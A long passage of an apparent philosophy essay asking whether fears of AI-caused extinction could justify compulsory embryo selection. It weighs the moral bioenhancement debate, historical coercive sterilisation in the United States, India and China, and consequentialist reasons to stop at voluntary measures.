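Harris's best-known objection comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that a treatment strong enough to prevent atrocities would have to make immoral choices impossible, and that goodness has no value in someone who cannot choose otherwise. He also doubts that any drug could weaken bad emotions without weakening good ones, since a moral person should feel a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people she loves.

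Persson and Savulescu answered the point about freedom by arguing that moral enhancement does not take away free will under either of two views of it. If people can be free even when earlier causes determine everything they do, they said, someone whose altruism comes from a drug can be as free as someone born with the same altruism. If a free choice is one that nothing fully determines, then the drug cannot fully determine it either, so the person remains free to do wrong.

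The dilemma concerns only Harris's claim about what the treatment would do to people's wills, not whether anyone may give it to them against their will. For example, a government that forcibly vaccinates a man may wrong him even though it leaves his free will intact.

Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every human mind and intervenes just before anyone decides to commit murder, torture or rape. The person changes their mind without noticing why. Harris compares life under such a machine to slavery. Rob Sparrow, who replied to Savulescu and Persson in *Better living through chemistry* (2013), likens it to being owned by a powerful master, which is still subjection even if the master is kind. Persson and Savulescu respond in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that the machine would leave people free to do almost anything else, including petty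 theft and tax evasion. They add that nobody has a right to commit atrocities, and that the freedom to commit them is worth far less than the victims' lives.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, still questions whether anything that removes the possibility of choosing to be good can count as moral enhancement. But that is partly a dispute about a word, since parents whose child the machine had saved might not care whether the murderer had undergone moral enhancement or something else. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, identifies the real gap in the objection. Harris needs to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good conduct that would replace it.

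Harris says he values freedom so highly that he would not wish to give it up to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice. This is admirable as a choice about his own life but harder to defend as a choice about everyone's, because extinction would also kill the people who would rather live with less freedom, and it would leave nobody free.

### Survival at any cost

The philosopher Vojin Rakić accepts more of Persson and Savulescu's argument than Harris does. He agrees that people often know what is right without doing it, so making them more intelligent would not be enough. But in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* he argues that moral enhancement should be voluntary, and he calls it a bias to assume that survival comes before everything else. As *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains, Rakić considers the freedom to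 choose to act morally an essential part of human existence. Compulsion would take that freedom away, so he regards it as a form of ultimate harm itself.

Persson and Savulescu replied that freedom is a matter of degree, which would mean a compulsory treatment might remove only a little of it. In *Moral Bioenhancement and Free Will* (2017), Rakić accepts this about political freedom but denies it about free will, which he thinks people either have or lack. In his view, people lose their free will if an outside power makes even a few choices impossible.

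A policy that inflicts ultimate harm cannot be justified as a way to prevent it, but compulsory treatment does not seem to inflict ultimate harm. The term means that worthwhile life becomes impossible, and people who had undergone the treatment could presumably still love their children and enjoy their work. In their 2016 paper, Rakić and the astronomer Milan Ćirković claim more modestly that compulsion inflicts "a degree of" existential harm, and they say that even totalitarianism is less bad than extinction. Someone who maximizes expected value can accept both claims, count the harm against the policy, and still favor compulsion if it reduces the risk of extinction enough.

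Rakić and Ćirković have a better argument about what compulsion would lead to. They think that preventing existential risks will require more surveillance and global coordination, both of which reduce freedom. New technology could also make a future dictatorship much more stable than past ones. They therefore see humanity as heading for extinction, totalitarianism or a future of morally enhanced people, and they place compulsory enhancement in a grey area between the last two. A mechanism of repression is dangerous even if its first operators behave well, because the longer it exists, the more likely somebody is to use it disastrously. Even someone who maximises expected value has to count that risk against compulsion.

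Rakić and Ćirković's own solution is voluntary moral enhancement, which has the weakness that Persson and Savulescu identified in 2008. As Crutchfield puts it, the people who volunteer are not the ones to be afraid of. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, also cites a critic who doubts that the public would want it at all. Rakić and Ćirković claim only that voluntary enhancement might significantly lower the risk, but it is hard to see how it could do so if one malevolent person is enough to end humanity.

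Rakić and Ćirković oppose compulsion but still reach an extreme conclusion. They hope that enhancement will produce "post-persons", who would make better moral judgments than people do now. They say that if post-persons ever judged it right to wipe out ordinary humans, the post-persons would be morally justified in doing so.

### Treating people and choosing embryos

Persson and Savulescu, two respected philosophers, openly argued from the risk of catastrophe to compulsion in a peer-reviewed journal, so critics of extinction-risk reasoning did not invent that step. It has not become the accepted view. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found the debate extremely polarised, with no consensus on any important aspect of it.

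In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu also mention controlling reproduction. In the passage Harris quotes, they note that humanity could avoid producing people who want to cause mass destruction if the population fell drastically, or through "mass genetic screening and selection". They set both aside because there is "no morally acceptable way of achieving these sufficiently effectively". This could mean that some methods are wrong even when extinction is at stake, or only that the acceptable methods would not work well enough. On the first reading, Persson and Savulescu, who came closest to the conclusion that critics fear, rejected coercive selection on moral grounds. They did not explain how that limit fits with their view that ultimate harm is indefinitely bad.

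Persson and Savulescu's proposal mostly concerns treating people who already exist, and it leaves them free to have children in the ordinary way. But they include genetic methods and regard children as the best candidates, so a genetic version might have to begin with embryos. Savulescu has separately argued for "procreative beneficence", the principle that parents should select the child expected to have the best life, although a moral reason to select is not a legal duty.

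A larger difference is that Persson and Savulescu think moral enhancement must be compulsory because a single untreated person could undo its benefits. The AI-risk case for embryo selection hopes for more people who can solve a hard problem, and a gifted researcher's work is no less useful because other families declined the procedure. Persson and Savulescu also expect the most dangerous people to be the least willing to take moral enhancement, whereas a couple who would rather conceive without IVF threaten nobody. They defend the God Machine by arguing that nobody has a right to commit atrocities, but that argument doesn't support a law that overrides such a couple's choice.

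Crutchfield's argument for secrecy does not support an embryo-selection mandate either. A government might hide a drug in a vaccine, but it could not hide IVF from the women undergoing it. The mandate would therefore need the penalties and enforcement that he gives as reasons against an open programme.

The two sides also disagree about cognitive enhancement, which bears directly on embryo selection. Persson and Savulescu warned in their 2008 paper that it would speed up science and so give more people access to weapons of mass destruction. They later explained that they did not want to halt cognitive enhancement, since faster science might be necessary to find methods of moral enhancement in time. Harris considers cognitive enhancement humanity's best protection against engineered diseases, asteroids and unforeseen dangers. He is therefore much closer than they are to those who hope that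 more intelligent people will make AI safe. Unlike Persson and Savulescu, he also refuses to trade freedom for survival.

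## Sterilisation and birth limits defended by predictions of catastrophe

Persson and Savulescu had no treatment to impose, so their argument was never put into practice. Sterilisation needs only a surgeon, and during the twentieth century officials in the United States, India and China used it on many millions of people, often without real consent. They defended it by predicting that society would otherwise decay, starve or outgrow its resources. Most of these predictions were of disasters less severe than human extinction. But the officials argued that a coming disaster justified state control over who has children, and critics say advocates of embryo selection are committed to the same reasoning.

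### Carrie Buck and compulsory vaccination

American eugenicists thought that "feeble-minded" people passed the condition on to their children, and feared that they would multiply until they overwhelmed everyone else. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let the heads of certain state institutions sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary insanity or "imbecility". The State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded chose Carrie Buck, who was 18, for sterilisation. Officials had labelled her, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded.

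Buck's lawyer challenged the law itself, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that since the nation sometimes asks its best citizens to die for the public welfare, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State", to prevent "our being swamped with incompetence". He also wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

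The vaccination case that Holmes cited, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), concerned a man who was fined five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccine. Vaccination and sterilisation both intervene in one person's body for the sake of others. But a vaccine also protects the person who receives it, takes nothing away from her, and stops her from infecting people nearby. Sterilisation permanently deprived Buck of the ability to have children, and all it prevented was their birth. Crutchfield's case for secret moral enhancement has a similar weakness, because it relies on public-health ethics without showing that the danger resembles an epidemic.

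Holmes did not examine the prediction. He wrote that, given the legislature's declarations and the lower court's findings, the justices could not say that grounds for the operation did not exist, "and if they exist they justify the result". He examined the procedure much more closely and praised it. The law gave Buck notice, a guardian, a hearing and two levels of appeal within Virginia. These safeguards could catch an irregular hearing, but they could not protect her from a false theory that everyone at the hearing believed.

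Buck probably had no disability. In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that someone in the family had probably raped her and that the family wanted to protect its reputation. The authorities later sterilised her sister too, on the grounds that the two probably had the same genes.

The genetics was also wrong. According to Alexander, eugenicists of the time thought that single recessive genes caused most undesirable traits. Even if they had been right, sterilisation would have worked slowly. Suppose that one person in 100 has a recessive condition. If people choose partners at random, another 18 in 100 carry one copy of the gene without having the condition. Sterilising every affected person before they had children would reduce the share affected in the next generation only from 1% to 0.83%, because most affected children have healthy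 parents who carry the gene.

Thirty-one states eventually had sterilisation programmes. Teaching American History reports that almost 70,000 people were sterilised, including about 20,000 in California, and that North Carolina continued until 1977. A later California judgment, *Conservatorship of Valerie N.*, puts the total at about 60,000. Courts still cite the Buck decision, although Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell*, calls its authority as precedent doubtful.

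### Ehrlich, Hardin and the fear of famine

By the 1960s the predicted disaster was famine. The world's population was doubling about every 35 years. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He also warned that without lower birth rates "mankind will breed itself into oblivion". He wanted the United States to control its own population through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

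Ehrlich was harsher about poor countries. He endorsed a proposal to stop sending food to nations that could not become self-sufficient even with aid. Its authors thought India was probably one of them. An Indian official named Chandrasekhar had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the US government should have pressed the Indian government to do it and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to help, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

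The book's last chapter considers what would happen if Ehrlich was wrong. He offers a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses little if God does not exist. Ehrlich argues that population control would save the world if he was right, and that people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier" if he was wrong. The bet looks safe only because he leaves out the harm to people who are compelled. If the state sterilises a man to prevent a famine that was never coming, he and his partner lose the children they might have had, and their parents lose grandchildren.

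Counting that loss does not necessarily change the answer. Suppose a famine would kill 200 million people, and forcibly sterilising eight million men would make it one percentage point less likely. The policy would save two million lives in expectation, or a quarter of a life per man sterilised. Anyone who thought forced sterilisation less than a quarter as bad as death would have to approve. As with the invented mandate, ignoring the far future would not have protected the people coerced.

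The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a different argument the same year in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. Each herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only a share of the damage it does, so they all add cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought births worked the same way when society shares the cost of raising children. He argued that appeals to conscience would fail because people who heeded them would have fewer children and be replaced by those who didn't. He proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", which he compared to the law against bank robbery. That law restricts robbers' freedom, and he thought nobody regretted the restriction.

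Hardin's argument fits birth limits better than an embryo-selection mandate. He assumes that each extra child uses up shared resources, but a couple who forgo embryo selection take nothing from others by doing so, even if other people would have gained from a more gifted child. A defender of the mandate could argue that safety from AI is a shared good to which everyone must contribute, as they do to national defence, which would make the mandate more like conscription than a law against robbery.

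### India's Emergency

India had offered sterilisation as a method of family planning since the 1950s. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a national emergency, jailed opposition leaders, censored the press and outlawed strikes. In April 1976 her government announced a population policy centred on sterilisation. Her son Sanjay, who held no elected office, took charge of the drive. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who writes that everyone agreed population control was vital "if the nation hoped to survive, let alone prosper".

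Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, describes how the campaign worked. Officials gave government employees quotas of people to bring in for sterilisation. Uttar Pradesh withheld the June 1976 wages of more than 24,000 health workers who had missed their quotas, and Bihar threatened to dismiss health staff who achieved less than half their target. Some citizens had to show a sterilisation certificate before they could get medical care, irrigation or subsidised food. In September 1976 alone, doctors performed 1.7 million sterilisations, as many as in an average year over the previous decade. About three-quarters of those sterilised in the campaign were men.

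A commission of inquiry under a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, later collected the official figures, which India's Ministry of Home Affairs republished in *Data on Sterilization* (2025):

| | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| All India, 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 |
| All India, 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |
| Madhya Pradesh, 1976–77 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Delhi, 1976–77 | 29,000 | 138,517 |

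The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people. Doctors in Uttar Pradesh sterilised more than 11,000 people who had fewer than two children, and 69 people over 55.

Nobody knows how many of the eight million were willing. The total was 5.5 million higher than the previous year's, which gives a rough estimate of how many would not otherwise have had the operation. Sur also cites a survey of four states in which only about 19% of those sterilised had sought the operation themselves, while 72% named the influence of government officials. The survey covered some of the places where the campaign was most aggressive, so the national share of volunteers may have been higher. Officials very likely coerced several million people.

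At the time, *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, an article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, listed several conditions for using force, including that voluntary methods had failed and that the programme would treat castes and classes fairly and do more good than harm. The article expressed doubt that India had given voluntary methods a fair chance. The economist Amartya Sen later argued in *Fertility and Coercion* (1996) that coercion is justifiable only if the alternative is dire, and that the disasters Ehrlich and others predicted had not happened. Educating women and giving them economic independence had lowered birth rates more successfully than coercion.

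Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977. Sterilisation became the main issue, her party lost, and the new government ended the policy. The damage to public trust lasted much longer. Sur estimates that in states with an average excess of sterilisations in 1976–77, the rate of public health-care use is now about 19 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The national average is 44%. Sur uses distance from Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest, to separate the effect of the sterilisation campaign from other differences between states. Distance from Delhi could affect health care in other ways, although Sur tests several and finds little sign of them.

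The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* argues that Ehrlich's book helped create a climate of fear in which policymakers and philanthropists took up sterilisation programmes. This is more plausible than Alexander's claim that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilisations, which gives Ehrlich too much of the responsibility. By Ehrlich's own account, an Indian official had proposed compulsory sterilisation before the book came out, and Sur attributes the campaign's intensity to Sanjay Gandhi. Foreign lenders also added pressure. According to Alexander, the World Bank made its help during the Emergency conditional on more sterilisations.

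### The projections behind the one-child policy

China's leaders got their population forecast from Song Jian, a missile scientist. Between 1978 and 1980 he adapted computer models from the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had forecast that growing populations would exhaust the world's resources. Song projected that China's population would pass three billion by 2050 if women went on having three children each. China already had about a billion people, and he estimated that the ideal population a century later would be 700 million or less. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh concludes in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded the leadership that one child for almost every couple was "the only way out".

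China's one-child policy was not the only way to avert the predicted catastrophe, because the birth rate had already fallen sharply before the policy began in 1980. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, show that births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.7 at the end of the decade, which was at least 70% of the whole decline up to the 2010s. After the policy began, the rate rose again and then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, despite the state's use of enormous force. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions.

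But the earlier decline happened under coercion. From the early 1970s the government required couples to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission until they had abortions. Whyte and colleagues think this coercion was the main cause of the fall in births during the 1970s. So one of the fastest declines in fertility on record is evidence against the claim that reproductive coercion never achieves its aim.

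The evidence indicates that China did not need the one-child policy. Chinese officials have claimed that it prevented 400 million births. The study behind that claim extended the 1950–70 trend in a straight line, which gave a projected 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory programme, the average had dropped to 22.0 by 1998. China's neighbours in East Asia reached very low birth rates through economic growth and voluntary family planning. Whyte and colleagues believe that a two-child policy with spacing between births would have lowered fertility further with much less suffering.

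### How believers in rights came to support coercion

In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that many eugenicists believed in individual rights but held false beliefs about the facts, which made coercion seem compatible with those rights. He therefore disputes the natural reading that the eugenicists forgot about rights and counted only results.

Buchanan describes several ways this happened. Some eugenicists thought society faced a public-health emergency so severe that it had to override ordinary rights, as it might during a plague. Others saw sterilisation as collective self-defence against people who threatened everyone else. Still others did not think the people they sterilised had full moral status, so they saw no rights to violate. Eugenicists could hold any of these views and still believe in rights, but each view relied on a false claim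 about heredity, danger or mental ability. Buchanan concludes that philosophers should study how institutions spread such beliefs and why the public trusts the wrong experts.

In a discussion of Buchanan's paper, the philosopher Phil Reed objected that setting rights aside to avoid a catastrophe is still a utilitarian argument. He also questioned whether eugenicists really believed in the catastrophe or used it as an excuse, and noted that Buchanan offers only one quotation, which is ambiguous, to show that they had self-defence in mind. If the emergency was an excuse, better science would not have stopped them. Stephen Kershnar, another participant, complained that Buchanan gives no argument that better institutions would have prevented the mistake.

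Buchanan seems right that there is a difference in principle. Someone who allows exceptions to rights only in emergencies will refuse to sterilise a woman for a modest public benefit, whereas a utilitarian may agree to it. But once both believe that civilisation is about to collapse, they can easily support the same law. This is awkward for advocates of embryo selection who believe in rights and think AI may soon kill everyone. If these advocates would make an exception for emergencies, parents' protection from a mandate depends partly on the accuracy of the advocates' forecasts.

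The parallel is limited because the denial of moral status has no obvious counterpart in the AI-risk argument, which does not require anyone to think that parents who refuse embryo selection matter less. Forst (2021), in *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, also doubts Buchanan's related claim that people misled about the facts can still have a firm grasp of justice, and asks how firm it can be if they are blind to actual injustice. Holmes is a good example, since he wrote that sterilisation was a sacrifice "often not felt to be such by those concerned" in a case that existed because Buck's lawyer was fighting her sterilisation.

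### Scott Alexander's dialogue on eugenics and Ehrlich

Alexander's essay is mostly a conversation between two fictional speakers. One of them, Adraste, wants society to keep the subject of eugenics taboo. She points out that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who founded the movement, wanted it to be voluntary and scientific, but his followers made it coercive anyway. She also argues that there is no reason to try eugenics if it offers little, and that governments will be tempted to use force if it offers a lot.

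Beroe defends voluntary eugenics, such as sperm banks for talented donors and payments to gifted people who have children. She replies that Adraste's argument could condemn almost anything. Osama bin Laden acted in the name of Islam, she says, but that is no reason to ban Islam. Adraste says she would be equally hostile to any other idea with a similar record among well-meaning Western elites. Alexander then brings up Ehrlich. Environmentalists supported far more forced sterilisations than American eugenicists did, yet nobody thinks this discredits saving whales. Beroe wants to judge both movements the same way, by separating their harmful ideas from their good ones.

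By the end, Beroe concedes that past atrocities should make people wary of acts that resemble them. She thinks those atrocities should rarely be used as a reason to restrict speech or belief, because a society that forbids discussion cannot correct its errors. Alexander says he agrees with her on this.

A third speaker, Coria, appears in a footnote and argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong. The trends of the 1960s pointed to disaster, and hardly any forecaster foresaw the Green Revolution, the new crops and farming methods that prevented that disaster. Ehrlich took his case to governments, which is what people ought to do when they think a crisis requires overriding rights. In Coria's view, individuals must respect strict moral rules, but a legitimate government acting within its constitution may break them for the public good, for example by seizing property or confining people to their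 homes in a pandemic. If such a policy fails, it is a bad policy, but the people who supported it in good faith were not wicked. Coria says the same about governments that followed Galton's successors.

Alexander rejects Coria's closing claim that Ehrlich and his opponents are all good people who differ only in how well they judge the facts. But he admits that the problem bothers him, because he finds it hard to see a middle position between Coria's view and support for a minimal state that is allowed to do almost nothing to its citizens without their consent.

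### Does a vote make coercion permissible?

India is a poor example for Coria. Indira Gandhi's government had jailed its opponents and censored the press before the sterilisation campaign began, and voters removed it at the first opportunity. China held no competitive elections. Ehrlich wanted the American government to put pressure on India, but Indian men could not vote in American elections. Even if democratic approval can justify coercion, it has to come from the people who will be coerced.

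Virginia's law is much closer to what Coria has in mind. An elected legislature passed it, a board and several courts reviewed Buck's case, and the procedure followed the constitution as the Supreme Court then understood it. Coria has to say that the state made a factual mistake but did not wrong Buck, which seems hard to accept. Buck was an inmate below the voting age of 21, and the legislators who passed the law could be confident that it would never apply to them. Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion" does not describe this, because a majority imposed the law on a small group who had no power to do the same to the majority.

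An embryo-selection mandate could avoid that fault by covering everyone, but the medical burden would still fall on women. More fundamentally, applying a law to the majority as well does not make it harmless to those who object. Someone forced to give up a kidney could reasonably say that her fellow citizens had no right to vote on the matter.

This also suggests an answer to Alexander's worry about a middle position. Most constitutional democracies already hold one. They let majorities tax people, take land with compensation and impose quarantines, but put some things, such as torture or religious belief, beyond the reach of an ordinary vote. A government can return property or pay for it, and a quarantine ends. Forced surgery on someone's reproductive organs is more invasive and often irreversible, so it is not arbitrary to allow the first group of powers and withhold this one. It is harder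 to say whether the protection should hold in a real catastrophe, and a vote cannot settle that. If compulsion would be permissible then, the danger would justify it, and the vote would decide only who has the authority to act.

Coria's defence of Ehrlich's character is more persuasive, because people can support terrible policies out of honest error. But whether the error excuses them depends partly on how carefully they formed the belief and what they do when it turns out to be wrong. In 1968 Ehrlich wrote as if the famines were certain. Asked about the book in 2015, he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

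### From these cases to embryo selection

Eight Supreme Court justices, a celebrated biologist and one of China's leading scientists used predictions of disaster to justify reproductive coercion. Advocates of embryo selection therefore have reason to distrust confident forecasts, including their own. Benson-Tilsen's forecast is less certain than Ehrlich's, but when the predicted harm is extinction, even an uncertain forecast can be used to justify coercing parents.

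It is harder to say how much distrust is appropriate. The cases here are famous because the predictions failed and the policies were brutal, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such predictions fail. A fair count would also include warnings that people heeded without coercion and disasters that happened after people ignored the warnings.

The record on whether voluntary programmes turn coercive is mixed. India and China both promoted voluntary birth control before they imposed it, as a slippery slope argument would predict. China's neighbours also promoted it, but reached similarly low birth rates without comparable abuses. Virginia's sterilisation law was compulsory from the start, so it is not an example of a voluntary programme becoming coercive. In his essay, Alexander cites Dor Yeshorim as an example of eugenics that has done good without force. The organisation tests Ashkenazi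 Jews for dangerous mutations so that two carriers of the same one can avoid marrying.

These cases do not settle the reductio. Holmes was wrong about heredity, Ehrlich about famine, and Song about the need for a one-child limit, but their errors leave open whether coercion would have been justified if they had been right. Because the forecasts failed, even someone who cares only about results can condemn these policies for causing immense suffering with little or no benefit. An opponent of coercion needs a different argument for a case in which the danger is real and compulsion would reduce it.

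## Consequentialist reasons to stop at voluntary measures

Someone can accept that AI may destroy humanity and that governments should do whatever has the highest expected value, yet still oppose an embryo-selection mandate. They might argue that a mandate would barely reduce the risk, that it might increase it, or that fallible people get better results by following a rule against such policies. Advocates of embryo selection can use these arguments only if they don't also undermine the case for research, information and subsidies.

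### The twenty-year delay

If a couple chose an embryo today, the child would be born in 2027 and would begin research in about 2047. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed two forecasters who expect AI to change the world well before then. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the forecast *AI 2027*, sees a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

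The child can help only if human researchers still matter in 2047. Even if full automation kills no one, one more gifted person adds little once AI does all the research. Erdil is the most sceptical of the three, so his figures give the child the best odds. If we treat his 20% and his 2040 median as points on one curve, they imply about a 4% chance of full automation each year during the 2030s. If that rate continued, the child would have a 37% chance of still having useful work in 2047. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe slightly different events.

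Children born through a stronger technology would start work even later. In the discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The first children would then start work in the 2050s, and on the same curve they would have a 25% to 30% chance of being in time.

Benson-Tilsen concedes most of this in a *FAQ* on AI timelines, where he writes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if advanced AI arrives within 15 years. He thinks nobody should be more than about 80% sure that it will, and Erdil is no surer than that. He also borrows the card-game phrase "play to your outs", which means that a losing player should assume the card that could save them is still to come. Likewise, if only a late arrival of AI leaves humanity a chance, people should prepare for one.

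The delay therefore shrinks the benefit of embryo selection without removing it. If the invented mandate's 0.05-point reduction in extinction risk assumed that the children would arrive in time, Erdil's figures cut it to less than 0.02 points. If we count only people now alive, the break-even harm per person coerced drops from about two years of life to about nine months, and many people would think compulsory IVF is worse than that. Voluntary measures don't have to meet this threshold, so a smaller benefit still counts in their favor. But on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the break-even harm only drops from 50,000 lives to about 18,500, so the mandate still passes easily.

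A mandate would also take longer to start than subsidies, which can begin with existing clinics. American IVF clinics would have to grow about fortyfold before every couple could comply with a mandate.

### Costs that grow with the stakes

As the number of future lives at stake rises, harm to parents has less influence on the calculation, but any extinction risk that coercion adds remains just as important because it is multiplied by the same number of lives.

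Backlash could be one such harm. Benson-Tilsen prioritises a pause in AI development over reprogenetics, and a pause needs public support. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he suggests that regulating AI depends less on brilliant ideas than on the slow work of explaining the danger, giving people time to absorb it, and negotiating. Conflict over enhancement could distract voters and politicians from AI and make it harder for countries to agree on a treaty. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

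Suppose that an effective AI treaty would cut the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that a mandate would make the treaty one percentage point less likely. The backlash would raise the risk by 0.1 points, twice as much as the invented mandate lowers it. The mandate would therefore increase the risk overall, whether 8.2 billion or 10^16 lives are at stake. These numbers are also invented, but a one-point effect on the treaty doesn't seem too large, given that India's sterilisation campaign helped to bring down Indira Gandhi's government and depressed the use of public health care for decades.

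This argument is weaker for dictatorships. China kept its one-child policy for more than three decades without having to face voters. A dictatorship would still have to consider other governments, and Benson-Tilsen worries that some governments might rush to build advanced AI if a rival enhanced its population without sharing the technology. Voluntary embryo selection could provoke opposition too, so the argument counts somewhat against subsidies. But people who dislike a subsidy can ignore it, whereas a mandate would force its opponents to undergo IVF.

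Greater intelligence could also speed up dangerous AI research. Benson-Tilsen divides this research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ones. Regulators can find the large data centres that Red research needs, but Blue research needs only ordinary computers and very good ideas, so it is harder to police and would gain more from cleverer people. Red research offers money and status, and it still attracts talented young people despite warnings about extinction. If alignment research is already behind, enhancement that sped up alignment and AI research equally would only make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen does not believe all of these arguments, but he says that some give him "real pause".

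If the mandate had a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by 0.05 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction would be only 0.01 points. At even odds it would be zero, whatever the stakes. The same doubt applies to voluntary selection, but compulsion makes it worse. Benson-Tilsen notes that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them into AI research, and that enhanced people who were persecuted might grow up reckless or nihilistic. A government that required parents to have gifted children for reasons of state would probably expect those children to serve its aims.

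Before expanding a voluntary programme, society could also see what the first selected children chose to do. One commenter on the post thinks at least one lightly modified generation must reach adulthood before anyone attempts larger changes. This advice is sensible in ordinary times but of little use to someone who thinks humanity can't wait twenty years.

### Who would have to be enhanced?

If alignment depends on a few exceptional minds, restricting who may have children can only reduce the number of such people, though not by much. Suppose that IQ follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that couples form at random, and that children on average keep 60% of the gap between their parents' average IQ and 100. Of the roughly 130 million children born in the world each year, about 4,100 would then have IQs above 160. Stopping every couple with an average IQ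 below 100 from having children would prevent 65 million births a year, including about 100 of those 4,100.

But the same curve can also be used to argue for a mandate. If every child gained three IQ points, the number born each year with an IQ above 160 would rise from about 4,100 to 9,400, because the curve falls so steeply at the top that even a small shift has a large effect. A critic can therefore argue that today's weak embryo selection might more than double the supply of exceptional researchers, but only if nearly everyone used it.

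(A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that a mean of 100 comes from rich, healthy countries. The true worldwide numbers are probably lower, though the proportional increase would be at least as large.)

The increase is less impressive as a reason for compulsion, partly because no government can impose a mandate on the whole world. A country with 3.6 million births a year, about as many as the United States, would gain roughly 150 people above 160 a year. Such people can also be found without a mandate. On the same assumptions, forty years of births have already produced about 165,000 people above 160, and almost none of them work on AI risk. Persuading 3% of them to do so would bring in about as many researchers as the first year of a worldwide mandate, some twenty years sooner. Benson-Tilsen could answer that people at this level are not clever enough to solve alignment, but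 then the extra 5,300 people produced by the mandate would not be clever enough either.

For every extra person with an IQ above 160, a mandate would add about 30 people above 145 and more than 300 above 130. According to Benson-Tilsen, alignment research gains most from extremely clever people, while research that makes AI more capable also benefits from people who are only somewhat clever. If he is right, a mandate that used today's technology might help capabilities research more than alignment research.

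With stronger technology, far fewer families would need to take part to produce the same number of exceptional people. If a method added 30 IQ points, about one in 44 children born to average parents who used it would exceed 160. Using it for one child in every 560 would add as many people above 160 as raising every child's IQ by three points. A much larger share of American parents already use IVF, so relying on volunteers seems realistic.

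Unfortunately, relying on a few minds can also be a reason to coerce a few people. Suppose the state took eggs and sperm from people with IQs of 160. On the assumptions above, their children would average 136, and about one in 26 would exceed 160. It would take about 137,000 such children to match the universal three-point gain. If each egg donor supplied enough eggs for seven births, the state would need about 20,000 women. A worldwide mandate would coerce thousands of times more people, so forced donation could do far less total harm even if it harmed each donor much more. Expected-value reasoning may therefore favor forced donation over the mandate that critics usually have in mind.

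A consequentialist can reply that the state could pay people instead of coercing them, since so few are needed. Paying 20,000 women $100,000 each would cost $2 billion, which is very little to spend on preventing extinction. Only a few men would have to volunteer, because one sperm donor can father many children. This reply fails only if the people whose genes matter most refuse at any price. A strict consequentialist could then object to forcing them only because it would have bad side effects.

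### Rules for people who can't trust themselves

The objections so far dispute the inputs to the calculation in favor of a mandate, but Yudkowsky suggests a reason not to trust humans to make that calculation at all. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he describes himself as "running on hostile hardware". Revolutionaries may sincerely believe that they are morally better than the rulers they overthrow, then become corrupt once they have power. They don't plan this, but inherit the tendency from ancestors who left more descendants because of it. A later rerun of the essay says there may be consequentialist reasons for humans not to reason as explicit consequentialists, because an act can seem to benefit others when it does not.

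The argument applies much better to mandates than to voluntary measures. Officials who decide who may have children, and how, gain power over everyone else, so they have reason to distrust their own conviction that humanity's survival requires mandates. A couple choosing an embryo doesn't have that reason, because the choice gives them no power over other people's reproduction. The companies that sell the tests have their own interests, which is a reason to doubt their figures, but parents who doubt them can decline the tests.

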